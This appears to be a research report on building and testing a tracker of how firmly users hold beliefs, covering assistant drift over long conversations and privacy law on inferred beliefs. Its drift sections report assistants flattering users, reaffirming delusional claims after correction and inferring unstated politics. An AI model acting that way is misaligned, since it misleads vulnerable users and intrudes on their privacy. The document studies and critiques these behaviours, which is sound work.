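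The researchers created nine fictional users and ran each through three conversations. In one, the assistant received periodic prompts intended to keep it grounded. In another, it received a safety-minded persona once, and the third had no intervention. After the researchers removed the prompts and other signs of the intervention, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored each of the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the assistant endorsed unsupported beliefs.

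Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. The effect was fairly consistent across users, since the *p*-value of 0.0078 was close to 0.0039, the minimum this test can produce with nine users. Periodic grounding and the one-time persona differed by only 0.03 points, but it would be easy to miss a modest difference with so few users.

Removing the prompts didn't fully hide which intervention the assistant had received. A simple classifier could identify it from the assistant's remaining text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The judges might therefore have responded partly to a change in style. They also scored whole conversations, so their scores don't show when an assistant started to endorse a belief.

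The main limitation for a conviction tracker is that the scores describe the assistant, not the user. An assistant might repeatedly endorse the migraine user's theory while she grows no surer of it. To test a tracker with this method, Liu and colleagues would need a belief rating for each user as well as a score for each conversation. Because the users were fictional, they would still need to check those ratings against real people.

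### What a sound test needs

People's own ratings are the best available measure of how strongly they hold their beliefs. A good test should therefore have people talk to an assistant and rate their beliefs, then compare those ratings with the tracker's estimates from the text alone. To learn whether the assistant changed those beliefs, researchers also need to randomly assign people to different assistants or to a control group.

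Such experiments can reveal which side of a conversation changed its position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated chatbots that took the opposite view. Their opinions changed 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those of people who only read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbots' stated positions moved 1.2 points. An annotator who saw the two sides converge in the transcript might have concluded that the people were changing their minds.

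A tracker should also have to beat the assumption that nobody changes. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people in a control group gave opinions before and after the experiment without talking to an AI, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94. A program that simply copied everyone's first answer would therefore have looked extremely accurate. A better measure is

1 − (tracker's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of predicting no change),

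which is 0 if the tracker is no better than predicting no change and 1 if it is perfect. By this measure, the best predictions in the PUPPET dataset from Shen and colleagues would score only about 0.2.

The correlation of 0.94 also suggests that ratings can be steadier than assumed in the earlier examples. If the slider's reliability were 0.94, the threshold for detecting a change in one person would fall from 31 points to 17. But people may have remembered their first answers, which would make the ratings seem more reliable than they are.

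The people in the test should not appear in the training data. Otherwise, a tracker could learn that a particular user always hedges and do better with her than with a stranger. Chuang and colleagues kept 132 of their 697 groups for testing. In a separate test, they held out 32 of the 107 topics to check whether a method works on new topics. A tracker for a general-purpose assistant would need to pass both tests.

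A tracker that reports uncertainty also needs a calibration check. Suppose it estimates a user's conviction at 67 with a standard deviation of 12, as the Kalman filter did in the earlier example. Her slider rating has its own error, with a standard deviation of about 11.2, so the gap between estimate and rating should have a standard deviation of √(12² + 11.2²), or about 16 points. Across many such estimates, about 68% of ratings should fall within 16 points of the estimate and 95% within 32. If only half fall within 16 points, the tracker is overconfident, and an assistant that relies on it will be too. The developer should repeat this check for people who are very sure, people who hold false beliefs and people writing in a second language, because a tracker can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors in these groups.

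Finally, stance and certainty need separate questions and separate scores. The *DEBATE* study combines the two in a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree". The PUPPET participants rated their belief and their confidence separately, so that dataset is more suitable here. Most people stay on the same side during a short conversation, so a tracker can get nearly every stance right while capturing almost nothing about certainty. If it reports that the migraine user believes in her supplement with a certainty of 85, and she rates her certainty at 60, a test that scored only stance would mark the estimate as correct.

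## How the assistant's own drift distorts the estimate

The simplest way to track the migraine user's conviction is to have the assistant estimate it as they talk. But by the fortieth turn, the assistant scores her latest message with all its earlier replies in context. If those replies began treating the supplement as the cure, the assistant may score "the supplement is what stopped them" differently than it would have at the start. Assistant drift, a change in the assistant's own statements or behavior as a conversation grows, can therefore make a steady belief seem to change.

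Each score is the user's conviction plus some error. If the assistant always scores a user 10 points too high, the error cancels when a tracker subtracts one of her scores from another. But if the error grows by half a point with each message she writes, a user whose conviction stays at 60 will seem nearly 10 points more certain by her twentieth message. The Kalman filter described earlier would not catch this, because it assumes that errors are independent.

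The user's belief may also have really changed, since agreeable assistants can make people slightly more certain. Her conviction, the assistant's agreement and the scoring error could all rise together, and we can't separate them using the transcript of one conversation. A benchmark such as BeliefShift would miss this problem, because the models it tests read conversations they took no part in.

Nguyen and Salim's results suggest one way the error could grow. The models they tested often judged whether a claim was true when asked whether the user believed it. If an assistant starts out doubting the supplement and later accepts it, its estimate of her belief may change too. This is an inference, because most research on drift measures models' statements about a topic rather than their estimates of a user's belief.

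### Models' answers before and after a long context

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) measured drift by asking a model a question, giving it a task that filled its context, then asking the question again. In some tasks, another model tried to change its answer, either in a debate or through ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. In others, the model read political writings of up to 80,000 words or researched a topic online. The researchers also measured behavior by giving the model a choice of actions that implied a position. For example, a model that supports veganism might or might not choose a vegan restaurant.

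This table gives the share of answers that changed, first for stated beliefs and then for behavior. In the persuasion column, the persuader relied on facts:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
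| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

The left and right halves of the table aren't directly comparable because the debates and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, while the reading and research covered politics. The models rated their agreement from 0 to 100. After a debate, GPT-5's rating moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side, and GPT-OSS-120B's moved an average of 13.4 points.

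An ordinary chat may move a model less. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and its opponent refused, so models could easily disagree on these topics. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had just asked twice. They measured the changes immediately afterward and don't know how long they last.

When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 faced a persuader for two to ten rounds, their stated beliefs changed early, but their behavior kept changing as the conversation got longer. Scoring a user's message is arguably closer to behavior than to stating an opinion, so a developer testing a tracker couldn't assume that the assistant's scoring had settled by turn 10 just because its opinion of the supplement had.

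Removing the relevant part of the context might not help either. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in the political texts that were closest in meaning to each question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with the 200 closest sentences masked. If chats work the same way, deleting every message about the supplement might not restore the assistant's original scoring.

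### Early guesses that stick

A tracker can also go wrong because the assistant judged the user too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the first message asked how long Jay would take to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

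Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when they received information over several turns than when they received it all at once. Laban and colleagues divide this loss into *aptitude*, how well a model does in its best runs, and *unreliability*, the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell a little and unreliability rose a lot. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong.

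People also reveal their beliefs in pieces. The migraine user might begin with "I think it was the supplement", mention her headache diary ten turns later, and only then add that her prescription changed in the same week. An assistant that decided early on that she was nearly certain might keep that judgment after hearing the rest. The rise in unreliability also means two runs of the same tracker on similar conversations could end with very different estimates, which adds random error to any drift.

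### Whether drift levels off

A scoring error that stopped growing would be easier to correct. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift tends to level off. They measured it as a divergence *D*, which is zero when a model would continue the conversation exactly as a reference model, GPT-4.1, would. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next:

*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a* + *bD*<sub>*t*</sub>.

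If *b* is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and *D* settles where the average change is zero, at −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this level was 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7.

The evidence is limited to three older open-weight models in conversations of about eight to ten turns. A negative *b* is also weak evidence that a force pulls the model back, because regression to the mean in noisy readings of *D* would also make *b* negative.

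Other studies give mixed results on whether drift levels off. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 between the first question and the first follow-up, then roughly leveled off. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models lost some previously working behavior in 40% to 73% of tasks over eight turns, and later turns rarely restored it.

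Even an error that levels off distorts part of a belief trajectory. Suppose the assistant scores the migraine user correctly at first, is 10 points too high by turn 10, and stays there. A comparison between turns 20 and 40 would be accurate because both scores have the same error, but one between turns 2 and 40 would show a false rise of 10 points. A reminder at turn 30 that brought the assistant back to its original standard would produce a false drop.

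### Newer models

Some of these problems have faded. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had fallen to at most a fifth of its original size. Models still had trouble with instructions spread over several turns, but less than before. Their tendency to match praise to the user's preference had grown.

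A report from UNESCO and University College London seems to contradict the first result. According to Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, all 15 models in one of the report's experiments gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate change under pressure, mostly at the first objection. The report names only two of the 15, so they may have been older models. Both findings could also be right, because Queen and Zou fit a trend across models, and an effect can weaken overall while staying strong in some of them.

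Models still lose accuracy when a task changes partway through a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy fell by up to about 30% when the simulated user's goal changed. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly all its accuracy when questions arrived in pieces and it could look up documents.

Flattery is more relevant to a conviction tracker than accuracy on tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models, including GPT-6-Astra, write replies at each point in real conversations, then checked the replies for undesirable behavior. It also tested 15 of the models on opening messages, and all 15 failed at least one check in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages. Part of the increase arises because a conversation gives a model several chances to fail. But Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also ranked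 much lower in longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often. Claude Opus 5.5 did better.

Drift can also make an assistant more careful. 404 Media reported on a test in which chatbots talked with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. The safer models became more cautious as the chats went on, while Grok and Gemini performed worst. Such a cautious assistant could still score users' beliefs unreliably, because it might start to read ordinary enthusiasm as a warning sign.

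### Delusional claims in and out of conversation

A model may misjudge a claim in conversation that it would judge correctly in isolation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen in conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The models correctly criticized claims they had affirmed in conversation when Luthra presented those claims separately.

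Luthra also tried to correct the models during the conversation by telling them at turn 4 to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or having them assess themselves. Each method produced explicit pushback, but the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original line.

Luthra's best hypothesis, which the study did not test, is that a model's earlier validating replies influence its later ones, so a brief correction can't outweigh them. Most of the interventions ran on one model, and the models themselves produced the self-assessment ratings. Stating the user's seniority or removing emotional content made no clear difference, but those results also come from one model and small samples.

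An experiment on older models found a similar contrast. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of them the first time and 18 the fiftieth. Most of the seven models corrected their own false replies when given those replies in a new conversation, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four.

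These results support scoring the migraine user's messages outside the conversation, but criticizing a claim is a different task from judging how firmly someone holds it. A model that recognizes a false claim more easily in isolation might also be more likely to judge whether the claim is true instead of how strongly the user believes it.

### Asking the measuring question in a copy

If the assistant has to do the scoring, a developer can at least keep the scoring question out of the conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this, called branch-based probing, in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. After each turn, they copied the whole conversation, asked a question in the copy, recorded the answer, and continued the original without the question or the answer.

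They used this method to study a game like Twenty Questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects, then answered yes-or-no questions about it. In each copy, the researchers asked which one it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the object game, and nearly every model changed its answer at least once in almost every game. The choices were stable only when they appeared in the context. An assistant told to "keep in mind" that a user is at 60 may therefore fail to do so, so a tracker should save the number outside the conversation.

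For the migraine user, the software could copy the chat after each of her messages and ask in the copy, "How sure does she seem that the supplement stopped her migraines, from 0 to 100?" She would never see the question, so it couldn't prompt her to give consistent answers. The assistant wouldn't see its earlier scores either, so it couldn't simply repeat them. Using a copy also keeps the question from affecting the assistant's later replies. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, found that asking models to state their own confidence made them give up their beliefs faster under persuasion. Asking about the user's confidence might also influence how the assistant responds.

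But the copy contains everything already in the conversation. If the assistant has spent twenty replies praising the supplement, the scorer reads all of them, along with any phrases the user picked up from the assistant. And if the software uses the score to adjust the next reply, the measurement affects the conversation after all.

Branching takes extra computation. In a forty-turn conversation, twenty copies contain 400 messages in total, compared with 20 if a scorer reads each of the user's messages alone. Branching adds less computation when the same model writes the replies and does the scoring, because the software can reuse much of its earlier processing of the history.

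### Checks for a moving yardstick

The most direct check is to score the same user message early and late in a conversation. A developer can insert "I'm fairly sure it was the supplement" at turn 3 and again at turn 39 of a copied conversation, and ask the assistant each time how sure the writer sounds. If repeated scores for the same message vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 40 such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 5 points. This requires only computation and no new users. However, a different score isn't always an error, because context can change what a sentence means. "Fairly sure" may be a retreat for someone who was certain ten turns earlier. A better version keeps the user's messages and the conversation's length the same but makes the assistant's replies neutral in one copy and agreeable in another.

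A separate model with a fixed prompt can avoid the buildup of context by scoring each message afresh, seeing, say, only that message and the two before it. The developer pays for another model call, and the scorer misses older context, such as the complaints about supplement companies that would reveal sarcasm. The scorer should probably come from a different model family than the assistant, because Queen and Zou found that models' preference for their own output has grown. A larger scorer isn't necessarily steadier, since *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) found that size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent as the context grew. The developer also has to keep using the same version of the scorer. When the provider retires it, someone must rescore old messages with its replacement, or a difference between the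 two models could look like a change in the user's beliefs.

Hiding the assistant's replies from the scorer prevents them from affecting the score directly, but it makes some of the user's messages impossible to interpret. "Yes, definitely" could answer "Do you think it was the supplement?" or "Could it have been a coincidence?" The scorer should return "no evidence" for such messages, which leaves fewer scores to track. Showing the scorer only the question she was answering would make some of these messages usable, though a leading question could bring back part of the bias. Comparing scores with and without the replies shows how much the replies change the scores, but not whether they mislead the scorer or help it understand her. Hiding the replies also doesn't remove wording she has borrowed from the assistant.

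Only a comparison with users' own reports can show which score is closer to what they would say. The developer could ask each person for one rating, at a randomly chosen early or late turn, so that nobody has an earlier answer to stick to. If the tracker's estimates match the ratings on average at turn 5 but are 10 points too high at turn 35, its scoring standard has probably shifted. The check interrupts every participant. With a text error of 20 points and a slider error of 11.2, it would need about 330 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference between early and late. A single rating from the migraine user couldn't reveal a drift that small in her conversation.

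## Privacy objections to inferring what users believe

To check a tracker for drift, a developer has to score people's messages, save the scores and compare them with what those people say they believe. This creates a record of users' beliefs, and safeguards address some objections to it better than others. Deleting data and scoring messages on the user's own device can greatly reduce the damage from a leak. Consent only partly addresses the objection to inferring beliefs that users haven't stated, and letting users correct the record only partly addresses the problem of wrong estimates. No safeguard fully removes the risk that people will stop thinking aloud if they know an assistant is estimating their beliefs.

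### Beliefs the user did not state

The migraine user might talk to an assistant about her headaches for months without mentioning politics, and a language model could still guess how she votes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They used texts from 3,511 Debate.org members who described themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and from about 2,000 Reddit users with well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. For each text, a model guessed the writer's party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers classified each person by a majority vote among the texts with the highest confidence rating.

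The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores, which take both missed and false labels into account. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A person's texts on non-political topics | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A person's texts on politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On Debate.org, the models inferred a person's party almost as well from arguments about religion as from arguments about politics, and they scored 0.69 on arguments about health. Posts about sports, music and fashion revealed less. The models also used names that have become politicized, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed texts that seemed political.

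Ordinary users would probably be harder to classify, because the study left out independents and the Reddit users were active partisans. Even at 0.80, about one person in five would get the wrong label. The models also predicted only which side people were on, and estimates of how strongly people hold a belief are much less accurate. But many people would object to an assistant guessing their politics from their questions about headaches, even if the guesses were often wrong.

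Assistants can act on guesses about a user's beliefs without a separate tracker. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this by giving ChatGPT remarks by invented people through its memory and custom instructions. The remarks did not state anyone's politics, yet ChatGPT's answers matched the views it could infer from them.

Real memories contain sensitive information too. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT memories of 80 people who had requested and donated their data. For 96% of entries, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. About 7% of entries contained the kinds of information that European law protects most strictly, such as health or religion, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Just over half of all entries described a person's state of mind. These were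 mostly wishes and goals, but about one in nine recorded a belief. One of these described a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. GPT-4o labeled the entries, and its labels for what counted as personal data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time, so the legal categories are approximate.

### What the GDPR protects

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behavior. A program that scores how strongly an identifiable user holds a belief fits this definition. The score is personal data even though it is only a guess, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts, that personal data includes opinions and assessments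 of a person.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, as well as data concerning health, unless an exception applies. A score for the belief that abortion should be illegal would need an exception. So would the migraine user's score, because it shows that she has migraines. A score for the belief that index funds are a good investment would probably fall outside Article 9, though the rest of the GDPR would still apply.

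In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the CJEU dealt with beliefs and traits that people haven't stated. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader could often deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that Article 9 protects data "concerning" health or sexual orientation as broadly as data "revealing" a belief. It reasoned that excluding data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly would undermine the protection that the law is meant to give.

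Strictly, the ruling covers only the publication, on a public authority's website, of data that indirectly discloses sexual orientation, but its reasoning is much broader. In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis advises companies that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough if an AI system can infer the same facts from the remaining data.

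An Austrian case is closer to a conviction tracker. Austria's postal service had used statistics to estimate which political parties people were likely to favor. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, the Administrative Court agreed with the data protection authority that these "party affinities" were protected under Article 9. People did not need to have stated a political opinion for the protection to apply. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company can't avoid it by pointing out that its guesses are often wrong.

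A very broad reading of Article 9 would be hard to apply, because if questions about health can reveal a person's politics, almost any long conversation contains data that could reveal a protected belief. But a company that builds software to estimate political or religious beliefs has a weaker argument that Article 9 shouldn't apply to it than one that only stores text from which somebody could infer them.

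The best reply to this objection is to ask users for consent. Article 9 allows processing if the user explicitly consents to it for a specified purpose. Article 7, quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A company will also struggle to show that consent was freely given if it denies service to people who refuse processing that the service doesn't need. An assistant can answer questions about migraines without scoring anyone's beliefs, so a company should let people use it with the tracker off.

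Even real consent has limits. A user who agrees to a tracker for her health beliefs may not expect it to reveal her politics. She also can't consent for anyone else. If she writes that her brother calls a supplement a scam and distrusts all drug companies, the assistant could estimate his beliefs too, though he may never have used the assistant. Consent answers the privacy objection for the specific claims a user chose to have tracked, but it does little for beliefs her messages unexpectedly reveal or for other people's beliefs.

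### The Digital Omnibus has not changed these rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited much of the protection in Article 9 of the GDPR to data that reveals a sensitive fact directly, which could have excluded many inferred beliefs. The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the head of the EU's group of data protection authorities said she was "quite relieved" by the decision.

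The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the current definition of personal data but would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks after a split in its largest group. For now, the GDPR's current rules on inferred beliefs remain in force.

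Two of the proposed changes could still affect a tracker. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb warns that the Council's text would presume that companies have a "legitimate interest" in processing personal data for AI, so they would not need consent. That would make it easier to score ordinary beliefs, but a legitimate interest alone doesn't lift Article 9's prohibition. The other change is an exception for incidental or residual sensitive data in AI systems. EU regulators have asked for its scope to be defined more clearly, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Data on users' religious beliefs would hardly be incidental in a tracker built to estimate those beliefs.

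### Freedom of thought

Human rights law offers a different argument against inferring beliefs. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of thought. States may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but never the beliefs themselves. In 1993, the UN Human Rights Committee added that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

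The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar principle in *Alexandridis v. Greece* in 2008. A lawyer taking his oath of office had to disclose that he wasn't an Orthodox Christian before he could make a secular declaration instead. The court found a violation and said authorities may not try to discover a person's religious beliefs.

Lawyers disagree about whether inference alone violates this right. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, has argued since 2017 that online profiling can threaten the freedom to keep one's thoughts private. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, also treated the freedom not to disclose one's thoughts as part of the right. On this view, it makes little difference to a person who has kept a belief secret whether she is forced to reveal it or someone infers it from her messages.

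The opposing argument is that people infer one another's beliefs all the time. A doctor who guesses that a patient doubts the diagnosis has not violated a human right. Freedom of thought is absolute, so if it prohibited all inference of beliefs, it would forbid even the doctor's guess, however good the purpose. The right to privacy is a better basis for judging most trackers because it allows courts to weigh the purpose of an inference against the intrusion.

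The freedom-of-thought argument is stronger if a government obtains the estimates or punishes people because of them, or if an assistant asks questions designed to expose a belief the user is trying to hide. Human rights treaties bind governments, so a user generally can't sue a private company under them. She would have to argue that her government failed to protect her.

### A record of what persuades someone

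A belief trajectory can indicate how to change a user's mind, while a single estimate indicates only what she thinks now. Suppose the migraine user's rating rises from 60 to 85 after she reads another patient's story but barely moves after she reads about a clinical trial. A supplement company would learn more about how to persuade her from those two changes than from the final rating of 85.

One change of 25 points could easily be measurement error, but errors partly cancel across many beliefs just as they do across many people. On the slider from the earlier examples, measurement error gives each before-and-after difference a standard deviation of 15.8 points. If an assistant argued for 25 unrelated claims over a year and the user rated each one before and after, the error in her average change would be

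15.8 / √25 = 3.2 points.

An average shift of about 6 points toward the assistant's side would then be enough to show that she tended to move that way, but not that the assistant caused it. A company could therefore learn how persuadable she is without knowing whether any particular belief had changed. This objection gets stronger the longer she uses the assistant, even if each estimate stays imprecise.

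The simplest safeguard is to delete past estimates of a user's beliefs. A Kalman filter needs only the latest estimate and its variance, so a company could overwrite the old values without making the next estimate less accurate. But the privacy objection would still apply unless the company also deleted the old conversations, because anyone with the transcripts could score them again and reconstruct the deleted estimates.

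The EU's AI Act restricts some uses of such a record but doesn't restrict keeping one. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. An assistant that used the migraine user's trajectory to trick her into stopping an essential medicine might break this rule. One that talked her into buying another bottle of a harmless supplement probably wouldn't, because the harm would be small.

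The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the rules cover inferring emotions from how a person types but not from what the person writes. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

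Another part of Article 5 bans AI systems that sort people by biometric data to infer their political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. A voice assistant could break that rule by inferring a user's religion from the sound of her voice, but not by inferring it from a transcript of her words. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), changes that Parliament approved in June 2026 keep the law's main provisions.

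### Leaks, court orders and sales

Thieves may steal a company's estimates of users' beliefs, and courts may demand them, even if the company has promised not to share them. An employer or insurer could read a leaked table of beliefs and scores much more quickly than thousands of pages of conversation. They might also mistake a rough guess, such as a score of 85, for something the user said.

US law gives people less general protection than the GDPR. The First Amendment limits what the government may do about people's beliefs, but not what private companies may infer about them. No general federal privacy law covers estimates of what users believe, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive users about how they handle data. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or in the phone numbers they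 dial, because they have given this information to a company. In 2018, it refused to extend that rule to long-term records of where people's phones have been.

California goes further than most states. Its privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's psychological trends, predispositions or attitudes. Californians can therefore ask a large company covered by the law for its estimates of how strongly they hold their beliefs. The law's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs, but not political opinions.

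State chatbot laws mostly address risks other than belief inference. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companies to disclose that their companion chatbots are not human and to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws don't prohibit inferring beliefs, and a company has to infer something about a user's state of mind to comply with them. A 2025 Utah law limits when companies can sell or share what users tell mental health chatbots, but doesn't cover general-purpose assistants.

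Deleting estimates at the end of each session is a strong safeguard, because nobody can steal or subpoena data that no longer exists. However, it also prevents the tracker from following a belief over months. Courts can also forbid deletion. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order applied to new chats until that September.

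A company could instead score certainty on the user's phone or computer and never receive the estimate. Models small enough to run there may be sufficient, since a small trained model beat GPT-5 at predicting how confident a sentence sounds to readers. But if the assistant itself runs on the company's servers, the company still receives the messages and could score them later.

A program on the user's device could also rewrite messages before sending them. Dash and colleagues trained open-weight models to do this. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In more than 94% of the rewritten messages, the sensitive information could not be linked to the user. But rewriting would remove much of the evidence that a conviction tracker needs. "The supplement is what stopped my migraines, so what dose should I take?" might become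 "What is the usual dose?", and the assistant would miss the chance to mention other explanations for the improvement.

Researchers and developers who audit many conversations can often work with averages alone, though averages can also expose individuals. Suppose a dashboard reports a mean conviction of 61.0 for 50 users. One user leaves, and the mean for the other 49 is 60.5. Her score must have been

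50 × 61.0 − 49 × 60.5 = 85.5.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figure. The noise is large enough that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Changing one person's score on a scale from 0 to 100 can move the average of *n* people by at most 100/*n* points, so a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 100/(*n*ε). With ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.1 points for 10,000 users and 20 points for 50. A developer could publish an accurate average for a large group, but an average for a small group would be nearly useless. The software still has to score each person's messages, so the developer should delete the individual scores after computing the average.

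These methods largely resolve the privacy objection for research and audits. But an assistant that tracks how strongly one user holds a belief over months needs an estimate linked to that user, and some privacy risk remains for as long as the company stores the estimate or the messages it was inferred from.

### Estimates that are hard to contest

A user can't correct an estimate that she doesn't know about. Dash and colleagues found that 5% of ChatGPT's memories had only weak support in what the user had written, and another 4% had none. Some of these only seemed unsupported because the judging model could not see files the user had uploaded. In a clearer example, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is probably right, but the same kind of reasoning could lead an assistant to record that a user believes a conspiracy theory she only asked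 about.

A tracker's flags are especially likely to be wrong when the belief it looks for is rare. Suppose 5% of users firmly hold an extreme political view, and a tracker detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 190, so only about 17% of its flags would be right.

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data and have inaccurate data corrected. But it is hard to prove that an estimate of how strongly someone holds a belief is inaccurate. If a company estimates a user's confidence at 85 and she rates it at 60, the company can still say that 85 was a reasonable prediction from her messages. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two scholars of technology law and ethics, argued in 2019 that European law gives people too little control over such predictions. They proposed a right to "reasonable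 inferences", under which a company making high-risk inferences would have to explain why its data was relevant and its method reliable.

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the part of Article 22 that lets people demand human intervention and challenge an automated decision. These rights cover only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone insurance because of a score for how strongly they hold a belief could qualify, but giving the migraine user a longer explanation of placebo effects almost certainly wouldn't.

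The best reply to these objections is to let users see and correct the record of their inferred beliefs. Each entry should show the exact claim, the estimate of how strongly the user believes it, the estimate's likely error, the date, and the messages behind it. A user could then change an estimate of 85 to 60 or delete the entry. Corrections should also make the tracker more accurate, because a user's own rating is more precise than a score inferred from one message. However, seeing the estimate first might pull the user's rating toward it, so the software should ask for her rating before showing its own.

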